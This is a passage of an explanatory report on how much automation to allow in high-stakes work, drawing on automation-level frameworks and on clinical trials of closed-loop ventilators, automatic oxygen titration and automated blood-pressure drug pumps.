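# How much automation to allow in intensive care, electricity supply and other high-stakes work

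## Levels of automation and the six criteria

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do themselves. In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the word for everything that computers and machines can do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people could do directly. This includes both thermostats and air defence batteries. In intensive care, ventilators change their own settings. On power lines, switches automatically cut and restore the supply, and some weapons can fire at an incoming missile without a new human order. In each case, somebody had to choose the level of automation, which is how much of a decision and its execution the machine carries out without a person.

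Six criteria recur in decisions about how much automation to allow: the time available to act, harm to people, environmental impact, cost, who is accountable for the outcome, and how reliable the technology is. These criteria often conflict, and no single formula settles the choice.

Autonomy is harder to define than automation. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), take their definitions from an international standard for ship terminology. An automatic process can run without human control under specified conditions. An autonomous process has also been designed and verified to run without human assistance under certain conditions. In their example, a ship's autopilot is autonomous in open water, where the officer knows that there is nothing to hit for long enough ahead. Among obstacles it is merely automatic,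 because the officer has to keep judging whether it is still safe to leave it on. If it is connected to a radar that warns the officer in good time, it is autonomous again, although it steers exactly as before. On this view autonomy has no degrees, because under given conditions a person either needs to pay attention or does not. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) is more sceptical of the word and argues that systems only ever have autonomy within bounds, much as people have only bounded rationality.

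A more practical vocabulary describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time, or nobody expects one to. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI in software security, thinks that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the speaker means in the loop or on it. On and out of the loop are just as easy to confuse, because the difference depends on how much time the person has to intervene. A supervisor who has half a second to press a stop button is effectively out of the loop.

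### The ten levels and the four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs underwater on its own, so an operator at the surface and a computer had to divide the work. The scale lists ten ways of dividing it. The table gives the scale as engineers usually quote it, with the person's position added.

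| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
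| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop if there is still time to stop it, otherwise out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

Rødseth and Wennersberg put the main dividing line between level 6, where the human is still effectively in control, and level 7, where the automation is. That seems to overstate the human's control at level 6, because if a distracted operator doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

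The scale has had many critics. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single line from "human" to "computer" implies that more automation always means less human control. A surgical robot is highly automated yet gives the surgeon finer control of the incision, while a land mine has little automation and little human control. Shneiderman would therefore plot the two on separate axes. He also quotes Sheridan's own remark in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

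Another weakness of a single number is that it rates the whole job, when a machine may do only part of it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this by splitting the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. For instance, a bedside monitor gathers a patient's pulse and blood pressure without help, does a little analysis when it sounds an alarm, and leaves the treatment entirely to the staff.

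The model also includes criteria for judging a proposed design. The first set covers the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill of the people who will work with it. The rest cover the reliability of the automation, the consequences of wrong decisions and actions, and how easily the parts fit together. For high-stakes work, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended low to moderate automation of the last two stages, deciding and acting. They reasoned that someone who has not been involved in the process may not understand it well enough to take over when the machine fails.

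Later work mostly agrees that the trouble lies in automating decisions. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, a review from Australia's national science agency, find that automating the gathering or analysis of information, or the execution of a decision, tends to bring more benefit and fewer problems than automating the decision itself. However, Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that models of this kind do not describe how operators of complex systems behave.

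### Six criteria

The stages are the parts of a job that a designer can automate separately. The designer uses the six criteria to decide how far to automate each one.

The time-to-act criterion is whether the time available is longer than the time needed. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to irreversible harm, and the time needed is how long a competent person takes to notice, diagnose, decide and act. Rødseth and Wennersberg write much the same test for ships as TDL > TMR. TDL is the shortest period for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator, and TMR is the longest the operator takes to understand the situation and assume control. They guess that TMR is less than a minute for an operator in a control room ashore and about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew.

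Harm to people depends on how many people the machine could kill or injure, and how seriously, by acting wrongly or failing to act. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, bases how strictly to examine a system's reliability on the worst damage its outputs could do if no human corrected them. A system that could cause bodily injury falls in the strictest grade.

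Environmental impact covers how much an error would damage land, water, air and wildlife, including through fires and emissions, and whether they would recover. Neither Ghanem nor Irons and colleagues list it as a separate criterion, perhaps because they had offices and laboratories in mind. It matters more in electricity supply, where a live wire can start a wildfire.

Cost includes equipment, staff, maintenance, and the losses from mistakes and interruptions. The question is whether more automation saves more than it costs, and for whom. Relying on people can be cheaper. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that if a shipping company pays an onshore operator anyway, leaving some of the complicated situations to that operator is usually cheaper than building automation for all of them.

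Assignment of responsibility means deciding in advance which person or organisation answers for the outcome. The question is whether whoever would be blamed for a harm has the power to prevent it. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should control the decisions they are held responsible for, especially when the stakes are high.

Technical reliability covers how often the machine does the right thing, in which conditions, and how it fails. Assessing it means asking what evidence exists for the conditions the machine will meet, and what safe state or manual mode it falls back to when it fails or leaves its limits. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of overconfidence in a machine's reliability. Shneiderman recounts that its automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor, and that the designers were so sure of the system that they left it out of the manual and did not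 train pilots to override it.

### Why reversibility matters under every criterion

The answers to all six questions change if somebody can undo an action before it causes lasting harm. Ghanem uses five criteria (consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability, and exposure to an adversary) and ranks reversibility first, because it "converts an error into a cost". If a wrong action is easy to undo, a person can review it afterwards instead of beforehand, so having little time matters less. The machine can be somewhat less reliable, since its mistakes can be repaired. Responsibility is also easier to bear when the responsible person can still put things right.

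In Ghanem's own field, a security program may block a suspicious source of traffic at once, provided that the block expires automatically. The program needs a person's approval to cut a working server off from the network if nobody has tested a way to restore the server automatically. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes similar levels for a bank. Software carries out reversible, low-stakes acts alone, staff review intermediate ones afterwards, a person approves anything above a threshold beforehand, and some acts are off limits to the software. Both schemes are proposals, as Ghanem reports no experiment and the bank's thresholds have not yet been calibrated.

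Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. If a utility cuts off the power, switching it back on undoes the harm for most households. For someone on a ventilator at home, the power has to come back before the ventilator's battery runs out.

### One device at four levels

Defibrillators are a good test of the levels and criteria because they all serve the same medical purpose but range from almost fully manual to almost fully automatic. They send an electric shock through the heart to end ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood. Without blood flow, the patient loses consciousness within seconds, and brain damage starts within minutes.

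With a manual defibrillator, a trained clinician reads the heart rhythm on a screen, chooses the energy, charges the device and gives the shock. The machine gathers the information and supplies the current, but the clinician analyses the rhythm and makes the decision, so the automation is at or near level 1. This keeps responsibility clear. It is also fast enough in a hospital, because the expert is already at the bedside and needs only moments. The clinician can also deal with odd rhythms and with patients who are still awake, where a shock-or-no-shock program would be less reliable.

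Semi-automatic defibrillators hang on the walls of railway stations and sports halls. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart rhythm. If it finds a rhythm that a shock can treat, it charges and a recorded voice tells the bystander to press the button. This is level 5, with a human in the loop. The bystander cannot check the analysis, or force a shock if the device finds nothing to treat, but can see whether anybody is touching the patient. Requiring the button press therefore protects the rescuers from harm, while the reliability of the analysis makes up for the lack of an expert. Cost is also a factor, because towns could not afford to post a cardiologist in every station.

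A fully automatic external defibrillator does the same up to the last step, then warns everyone to stand clear and gives the shock itself. That is roughly level 6. It can save time, because a frightened bystander may hesitate over the button and every second of delay harms the patient. But it removes the bystander's check that nobody is touching the patient. Which matters more depends on how often bystanders freeze and how often people fail to move away, both of which can be measured.

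An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock with no person involved. It sits at about level 8, since it keeps a record that the clinic can read later. Shneiderman groups it with airbags and anti-lock brakes, as a device that has to act too fast for human intervention and so needs extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. If the patient is asleep or alone, there is no limit to how long a person might take to respond. Because the device is expensive, doctors implant it only in patients they already know to be at serious risk. Responsibility shifts to those who act beforehand, namely the manufacturer and the doctor who sets the heart rates at which the device reacts. Environmental impact is not a significant factor in any of the four.

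All four involve the same risk of death, so harm to people cannot by itself determine the level of automation. The advice to keep automation low or moderate when stakes are high would rule out the implant. So would Ghanem's framework, which permits full autonomy only for actions that have low consequences and can be undone quickly and automatically. Such rules are based mostly on the harm of acting wrongly. They suit software security, where an action that needs approval can often wait, but they suit cardiac arrest badly because delay kills. *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation* (2020) fits better because it sorts decisions by ambiguity as well as by stakes, and it treats unambiguous decisions with high stakes as a hard case. Defibrillation is mostly a decision of that kind. Automation is the better choice here because a program can reliably recognise the fatal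 rhythm and nobody else may be there to do it.

### What automation does to the people who watch it

Levels 5 and 6 add safety only if the person is able to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In one test, all the pilots who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. In a 2005 simulation, air traffic controllers worked with a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed, considerably fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they handled the traffic by hand.

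More reliable automation makes over-reliance worse. Ghanem cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts lost their vigilance because the automation was so consistently right, and regained it when the reliability varied. Buçinca and colleagues tested a countermeasure in which people recorded their own judgement before seeing the machine's output. It reduced over-reliance, but it takes time that emergency teams lack.

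In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had described a deeper problem decades earlier. She considered designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate the easy parts of the job, because those are the parts they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

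Both of those jobs are harder than they look. Even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem either, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time.

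Taking over is worse, partly because manual skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, and will take the controls when the plant is already behaving strangely. The operator also loses track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has not had that time. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was past control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. This complicates the first of the six criteria, because the time an operator needs to take over is not fixed and probably grows the longer the automation works well.

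Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If it develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Medicine does not have that last option. For slower failures, operators can take manual control for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability, even though their procedures and training would rarely work without it. Bainbridge calls it "perhaps the final irony" that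 the systems that hardly ever need a person may need the most expensive operator training.

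## Ventilators and oxygen devices that adjust themselves

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough on their own. It may run for weeks, and its settings have to stay right the whole time, even as the patient gets better or worse and the right settings change. Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood if the breaths are too small, and the lungs overstretch if they are too large. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* (Merola, Battaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes how the inflammation from overstretching can reach the kidneys, liver and brain.

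Some ventilators now change their own settings by closed-loop control. The device measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts its output, as a thermostat does with room temperature. One of the most elaborate examples is INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. Simpler devices do the same for the oxygen that patients breathe through a tube under the nose.

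### How INTELLiVENT-ASV works

Staff first enter the patient's height and sex. The ventilator uses these to calculate a predicted body weight, because lung size depends on height and hardly at all on actual weight. A clip on the finger measures oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Another sensor measures the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out, and a third the flow of air.

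Staff also choose the patient's condition, which can be normal lungs, acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe inflammation of the lungs), chronically high carbon dioxide, or brain injury. Each condition has default target ranges that staff can change. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal of the main trial of the device, the trial's targets for normal lungs were 92–96% for oxygen saturation and 35–45 mmHg for carbon dioxide. The saturation target was 95–99% for brain injury and 88–94% for ARDS.

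Two controllers then work side by side. The first adjusts the minute volume, the total amount of air delivered per minute, to keep carbon dioxide in range. A ventilator can deliver the same minute volume in a few large breaths or many small ones. Suppose that 150 ml of every breath only fills the windpipe and other airways, where no gas exchange takes place. Fourteen breaths of 500 ml and twenty breaths of 350 ml both come to 7 litres a minute, but the first pattern delivers 4.9 litres of air that can take part in gas exchange (14 × 350 ml), and the second only 4 litres (20 × 200 ml). Large breaths are more efficient but stretch the lungs more. According to *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements*, the ventilator balances these effects with two physiological equations. It uses the Otis equation to find the combination of breath size and rate that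 takes the least work, and the Mead equation to keep the pressure that inflates the lungs low.

The second controller manages oxygen by adjusting the percentage of oxygen in the air and the PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure), the pressure left in the lungs after a breath out to stop the small air sacs from collapsing. It follows published tables that pair oxygen percentages with pressures. *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, a 2024 trial, describes all of these adjustments as breath by breath, which means many times a minute.

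The ventilator also handles part of the weaning, the gradual withdrawal of support. Once the patient has started and ended at least five breaths in a row unaided, it can switch from delivering breaths to supporting the patient's own. A function called Quick Wean then lowers the support in steps. If staff allow it, the ventilator also tests the patient on minimal support for about 30 minutes, and returns to the previous level if the patient cannot cope.

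### What the clinician keeps

The clinician chooses the targets and limits each setting. In the protocol of *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, for instance, the ventilator may set PEEP only between 5 and 12 cmH2O and oxygen only between 30% and 100%. Other limits are built in. According to Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT ASV faq troubleshooting quick guide*, the automatic controller does not go above 200% of the normal minute volume. A clinician who thinks the patient needs more has to switch that controller to manual, and can then go up to 350%. For patients with a brain injury or chronically high carbon dioxide, staff set the PEEP by hand. Staff can override any setting at any time, and they alone decide when to take the breathing tube out.

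The ventilator is at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for the settings, since it acts and displays what it has done, and close to level 1 for the goals. The person is on the loop as long as someone is near enough to the bed to step in.

The automation also relies on indirect measurements. Sensors measure exhaled carbon dioxide to estimate the level in the blood, but the two can differ widely in lung disease, so staff compare them using a blood test and adjust the target if necessary. The finger clip's oxygen readings can also be misleading. Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024) forbids automatic oxygen control if the patient has abnormal haemoglobin, has received dyes into a vein, or has a blood test that differs from the clip by more than 5 percentage points. It also forbids using the ventilation controller during cardiac arrest.

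### The ACTiVE trial

Until recently, no trial of this mode had been large enough to show whether patients did better. The ACTiVE trial was designed to find out. Its report, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), which JAMA put online in December 2025, covers adults in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland who had been on a ventilator for less than an hour and looked likely to need it for at least a day. The investigators randomly assigned 1,514 patients and analysed 1,201, with 602 on INTELLiVENT-ASV and 599 on conventional ventilation. Because ventilation could not wait, doctors enrolled patients first and asked for written consent within 72 hours. They did not get it for about a fifth of each group and had to drop those patients, which accounts for most of the difference between the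 two totals.

The conventional group received good care. Staff followed a protocol that kept breaths small and pressures low, and they checked at least three times a day whether the patient could manage with less support. The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died were counted as having zero.

| Outcome | Automated | Conventional |
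|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days by day 28 (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths by day 28 | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mostly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |
| In the "critical" zone of ventilation (13% of patients had data) | 26.9% | 45.0% |

The odds ratio for ventilator-free days was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06), where 1 means no difference. The trial therefore found no evidence that automation gets people off the ventilator sooner, but it did not prove that the two methods are equivalent. Among survivors, the confidence interval for the difference in time on the ventilator ran from roughly zero to 1.4 extra days with automation.

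Breathing quality was clearly better with automated ventilation. The trial's protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), defines quality as the time spent in predefined zones of ventilation during a 24-hour period soon after the start. The odds of being in a better zone were 1.5 times as high with automation (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 1.57). However, only 13% of patients had enough data, and The Bottom Line notes that the criteria for the zones were subjective. Severe lack of oxygen, severe excess of carbon dioxide and rescue treatments were less common in the automated group, but none of these differences remained statistically significant after the investigators corrected for the number of comparisons.

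One reason better ventilation did not lead to better outcomes is that the breaths were already small in both groups when the trial began, which left little to improve. Many of the patients were also on a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and fine-tuning their breaths may have made little difference to whether they recovered. In both groups, clinicians decided when to take the tube out, so the main outcome depended heavily on the one decision that the investigators had not automated.

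ACTiVE did not measure workload, even though saving work is probably the best remaining argument for the device. The protocol lists Hamilton Medical's research department among its authors' affiliations, but a manufacturer's involvement is less of a worry when the main result is negative.

### Fifty-one smaller trials

Earlier evidence is consistent with this. In *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings*, Goossen, Schultz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 51 randomised trials (45 in adults and six in children) of six automated modes. They concluded that the automated modes choose settings at least as well as intensive care staff, but they did not pool the results because the trials measured too many different things. Only five trials involved more than one hospital. Several of the reviewers also worked on ACTiVE.

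Eight of the trials tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, the largest with 265 patients. Ventilator settings were better than with conventional care in four of the trials and no different in the other four. None of the eight found better outcomes for patients. Five measured some aspect of the staff's work, usually how often somebody had to change a setting by hand, and all five found a reduction. Given these findings, the result of ACTiVE should not have been very surprising.

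Some earlier results were more favorable. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* cites a Cochrane review of 21 trials of several products, with 1,676 patients in total, in which automated systems significantly shortened weaning and time on the ventilator, without a strong effect on mortality. If the conventional groups in these trials did not get the regular checks that ACTiVE's did, it was easier for the automated systems to do better.

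Evidence on safety is the weakest part of this literature. Studies seldom reported adverse events, and Goossen and colleagues suspect that researchers either did not collect them systematically or left them out. In one trial, staff had to switch off a different automated mode, PAV+, in a large proportion of patients. The reviewers also found no study that examined workload in enough detail. Fewer manual adjustments may not mean less work if a nurse spends the time saved checking what the ventilator has done.

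### Automatic oxygen in the SAVE-O2 AI trial

Most hospital patients who need extra oxygen get it through a nasal tube or a mask rather than a ventilator, and a nurse turns the flow up or down. In the hospitals that took part in SAVE-O2 AI, staff typically checked the oxygen every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. Adit Ginde, one of the investigators, said in a statement from the University of Colorado's medical campus (CU Anschutz, 2026) that clinicians still manage oxygen largely through repeated manual adjustments.

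The device in the trial, the O2matic PRO100, reads blood oxygen saturation from a finger clip and sets the oxygen flow between 0 and 15 litres a minute. *Effect of Automated Oxygen Titration during Walking on Dyspnea and Endurance*, an earlier trial of the manufacturer's technology in walking patients, describes adjusting the flow every second based on the average saturation over the previous 15 seconds.

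The SAVE-O2 AI trial enrolled 300 adults at four US hospitals, all on 1 to 10 litres of oxygen a minute after an acute respiratory illness, injury, burn or urgent operation. For up to 72 hours, a device automatically controlled the oxygen of 152 patients, while nurses and respiratory therapists adjusted it by hand for the other 148. The target for all patients was an oxygen saturation between 90% and 96%. Douin reported in *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* that patients on the device spent 85% of the time in that range, compared with 63% for those under manual control. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 25).

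Most of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen. Time above 96% fell from 29% to 9%, while time below 88%, which is more obviously dangerous, fell from 3.6% to 2.0%. Patients on the device used less oxygen, about 2,300 litres a day against 2,990, but the confidence interval just included no difference. It was not clear that they came off oxygen sooner. An appraisal of the paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Critical Care Reviews lists 14 cases of respiratory failure and four deaths with the device, and 11 cases and five deaths without it. These numbers are far too small to show benefit or harm.

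Each patient wore two finger clips, one for the device and one for the hospital's own monitor. Automation added 28 percentage points to the time in range according to the device's clip, but only 14 according to the hospital's. Some gap like this is normal in any closed loop. If the device's clip reads two points too high, the controller will hold its own reading at an ideal 93% while the patient is really at 91%. The hospital's figure is therefore the better guide, and 14 points is still a large improvement.

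In one case, a sleeping patient's sensor clip gave a poor signal, so the device raised the oxygen flow to 15 litres a minute, and the patient had a nosebleed. The injury was minor, and the investigators then required humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute. But the device had followed its algorithm using bad data, with nobody watching. Its alarms also sounded only in the patient's room, so the hospital's own clip had to stay connected to the central monitors.

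The patients were fairly stable. The investigators screened 2,663 people and excluded 1,455 because they were about to stop needing oxygen and 252 because they were about to need stronger support. The device was not cleared for routine use in the United States during the trial, though the University of Maryland School of Medicine says it is approved in Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

### What the FDA and the IEC standard ask for

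The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices companies may sell in the country, has considered the problem of bad sensor signals. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers any device that uses feedback from a sensor to control a bodily variable, including ventilators and automatic drug pumps. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can take another approach if it satisfies the law. For much of the detail, the guidance refers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. The standard covers usability, alarms, logging, fallback modes and how the device responds to disturbances.

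Manufacturers should establish how accurate a sensor's readings are in the intended patients, how far they lag behind changes in the body, and what the controller does when the signal is poor or missing. A sensor that is accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough for a controller, because a nurse using a monitor can look at the patient and disbelieve the number. Some devices may also need to check their own sensors and switch to a backup or a fallback mode.

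In the FDA's example of a fallback, a sensor comes loose from a patient who is receiving a drug. The device alerts the staff and continues at a fixed, predetermined rate. It should also show how much drug it has already given, how the patient's vital signs have changed and why it switched mode. If the fallback relies on a person, the manufacturer should allow for that person's reaction time and verify that users can do what the design expects. The FDA also recommends hard limits on what the controller can deliver. For instance, a machine that mixes anaesthetic gas should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, the level in ordinary air.

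Judging by the guidance and its references to the standard, neither document sets a maximum level of automation. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify the human errors associated with their chosen level, and names automation bias, complacency, loss of situational awareness and loss of skill. It also describes a medical version of Bainbridge's hidden fault. Suppose a patient's pneumonia is getting worse while an automatic device keeps raising the oxygen. The saturation stays at 93% and no alarm sounds. Under manual control, the saturation would have fallen and a nurse would have come to the bed. So the device should display how much treatment it is giving, and warn staff if it has been at its maximum for longer than expected.

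Under the regulator's guidance, trainees should learn the modes and their limits, and may also need to experience complacency and automation failures in practice sessions so that they recognise them later. If the instructions tell the user to notice a dangerous situation and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Many systems with a human on the loop would struggle to meet that requirement. The guidance is less detailed on controllers built with machine learning, and their makers should ask the agency for individual advice.

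### Is matching skilled staff enough?

If automation does about as well as good staff and patients are no better off, the obvious remaining reason for a hospital to buy it is to save labour. Evidence that it does comes from the INTELLiVENT-ASV trials and from trials in premature babies, whose oxygen needs constant adjustment. *The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants*, a meta-analysis of seven trials, found a large fall in manual adjustments per hour, though the results varied widely between trials. Nobody has shown that this lets a unit run safely with fewer nurses, or lets the same nurses do something more useful. Neither ACTiVE nor SAVE-O2 AI measured nursing time or cost, so it is unknown whether the devices save as much money as they cost.

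Consistency is the second candidate, and here the evidence is good. Both trials suggest that a machine that is always at the bedside keeps patients in range for more of the time. But a machine will also apply a badly chosen target consistently, and more time in range is useful only if the range matters. Critical Care Reviews cites three large trials in ventilated patients (UK-ROX, HOT-ICU and ICU-ROX) in which giving less oxygen brought no major clinical benefit. The O2matic's main achievement was to give less oxygen.

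The most attractive argument for automation is that it could bring expert care to places without experts. The Bottom Line raises this possibility for hospitals with fewer resources, and the US military, which paid for most of SAVE-O2 AI, has an obvious interest in treating casualties where staff and oxygen are short. In such places the machine would be compared with whoever was available, rather than with a Dutch intensive care team following a protocol, and it might do much better. No trial discussed here was designed to test this. Most of the studies in Goossen and colleagues' review took place in centres experienced in ventilation, and staff in the 2024 crossover trial had extensive training on the device.

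Every one of these devices relies on a person to take over when it fails. Field hospitals and understaffed wards, which gain most from the automation while it works, are the least able to do that. INTELLiVENT-ASV is intended only for professionals trained to use it, and the O2matic needs mains electricity, with a battery that lasts up to three hours.

There are other arguments against these devices besides missing benefits. ACTiVE's control group shows that a written protocol and regular checks can match an expensive ventilator mode, so a hospital with poor ventilation might do better to start there. Staff who no longer adjust ventilators may lose the ability, which would not show up in a trial where everyone already had it. Skin colour can also bias the oxygen readings from finger clips. SAVE-O2 AI included patients with a wide range of skin tones and the device helped in all groups, but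 a controller cannot correct an error in the only measurement it has. A trial of ACTiVE's size could easily miss a rare and serious failure, so The Bottom Line's verdict that it "establishes safety" seems too strong.

The case for automation looks stronger on ordinary wards than in well-staffed intensive care. If a nurse can come only every four to eight hours, a patient may spend much of the day on the wrong amount of oxygen. Even the hospital's own clips showed a clear improvement with automation. In an intensive care unit like those in ACTiVE, the choice can reasonably depend on how short-staffed the unit is.

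### The criteria that decided the level

Ventilator settings need correcting again and again, day and night, and staff can't stand at every bed, which favours automating the adjustments. Speed is a weaker reason to automate than it is with a defibrillator, because a competent nurse can usually correct a ventilator setting well before it does lasting harm.

Designers could automate ventilators this far, even though the machines can kill, because their adjustments can be reversed. If a breath is slightly too large, the next one can be smaller, and the limits stop a run of small errors from adding up to a big one. Removing the breathing tube remains entirely with the clinician, because a patient who turns out not to be ready needs it put back in, which is risky.

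Technical reliability limited when the controllers could be used. Staff must turn off the oxygen controller for patients whose finger clip is likely to give misleading readings, and the ventilation controller in situations such as cardiac arrest. The manufacturer is responsible for a controller that goes outside its limits, and the clinician is responsible for setting the targets and watching over the patient. This division is fair in a unit where a nurse is a few steps away, but less fair on a ward where the alarm sounds only in the patient's room. Cost has not yet been measured and could still change the decision either way. Environmental impact played no real part.

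## Blood-pressure drugs, automatic pumps and AI treatment advice

A severe infection, heavy bleeding or a failing heart can lower a patient's blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough blood, a state called shock. Intensive care staff monitor mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, and usually try to keep it at 65 mmHg or a little higher. If it drops well below that, they have minutes to act, much less time than they have to adjust most ventilator settings. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, note that even brief episodes of low pressure are associated with kidney injury, heart injury and death. The sickest patients have the most episodes, so some of that harm probably has other causes.

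Staff treat shock with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The most common is norepinephrine. A motorised pump pushes it out of a syringe, and a nurse titrates the dose, which means adjusting the rate, waiting for blood pressure to respond and adjusting again. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so a dose that is slightly too high is easy to undo, but an empty syringe can become an emergency almost at once. Too much of the drug strains the heart and, rarely, causes gangrene in the fingers and toes.

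Adjusting blood-pressure drugs by hand is slow. Clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a drop in pressure, and patients on norepinephrine spend about half their time outside the target range (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*). In a study cited in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026), intensive care nurses with detailed instructions to change the dose every one or two minutes took a median of 32 minutes to reach the target pressure.

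*Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation* (Patel, Goenaga-Diaz and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which intensive care patients on vasopressors spent 60% of the time with blood pressure above 70 mmHg. Patel and colleagues think this inaccuracy is partly deliberate, because staff consider high pressure less dangerous than low pressure and an exact target takes more work to hold.

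### From the artery to the syringe

An automatic pump needs a blood-pressure signal. An ordinary arm cuff gives a reading about once a minute at best. A finger cuff measures every beat, but it loses accuracy when the vessels in the finger narrow, as they do under vasopressors. The most reliable source is a thin tube in an artery, connected to a pressure sensor beside the bed.

Even that signal can be wrong. Readings jump when a nurse flushes the tube or draws blood from it. If somebody raises the bed by 10 cm and leaves the sensor where it was, the reading will be about 7 mmHg too high, and the pump will give too little drug. Software can filter out brief disturbances. In *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008) tested a system that took a reading every ten seconds and used the median of 42, so a single flush hardly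 affected the result. Waiting for 42 readings meant the system could change the dose only every seven minutes. This kind of filter would not detect the error from the raised bed, because the false readings are steady and plausible.

Next comes the control rule. Many of these pumps use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is also common in cruise control and air conditioning:

u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

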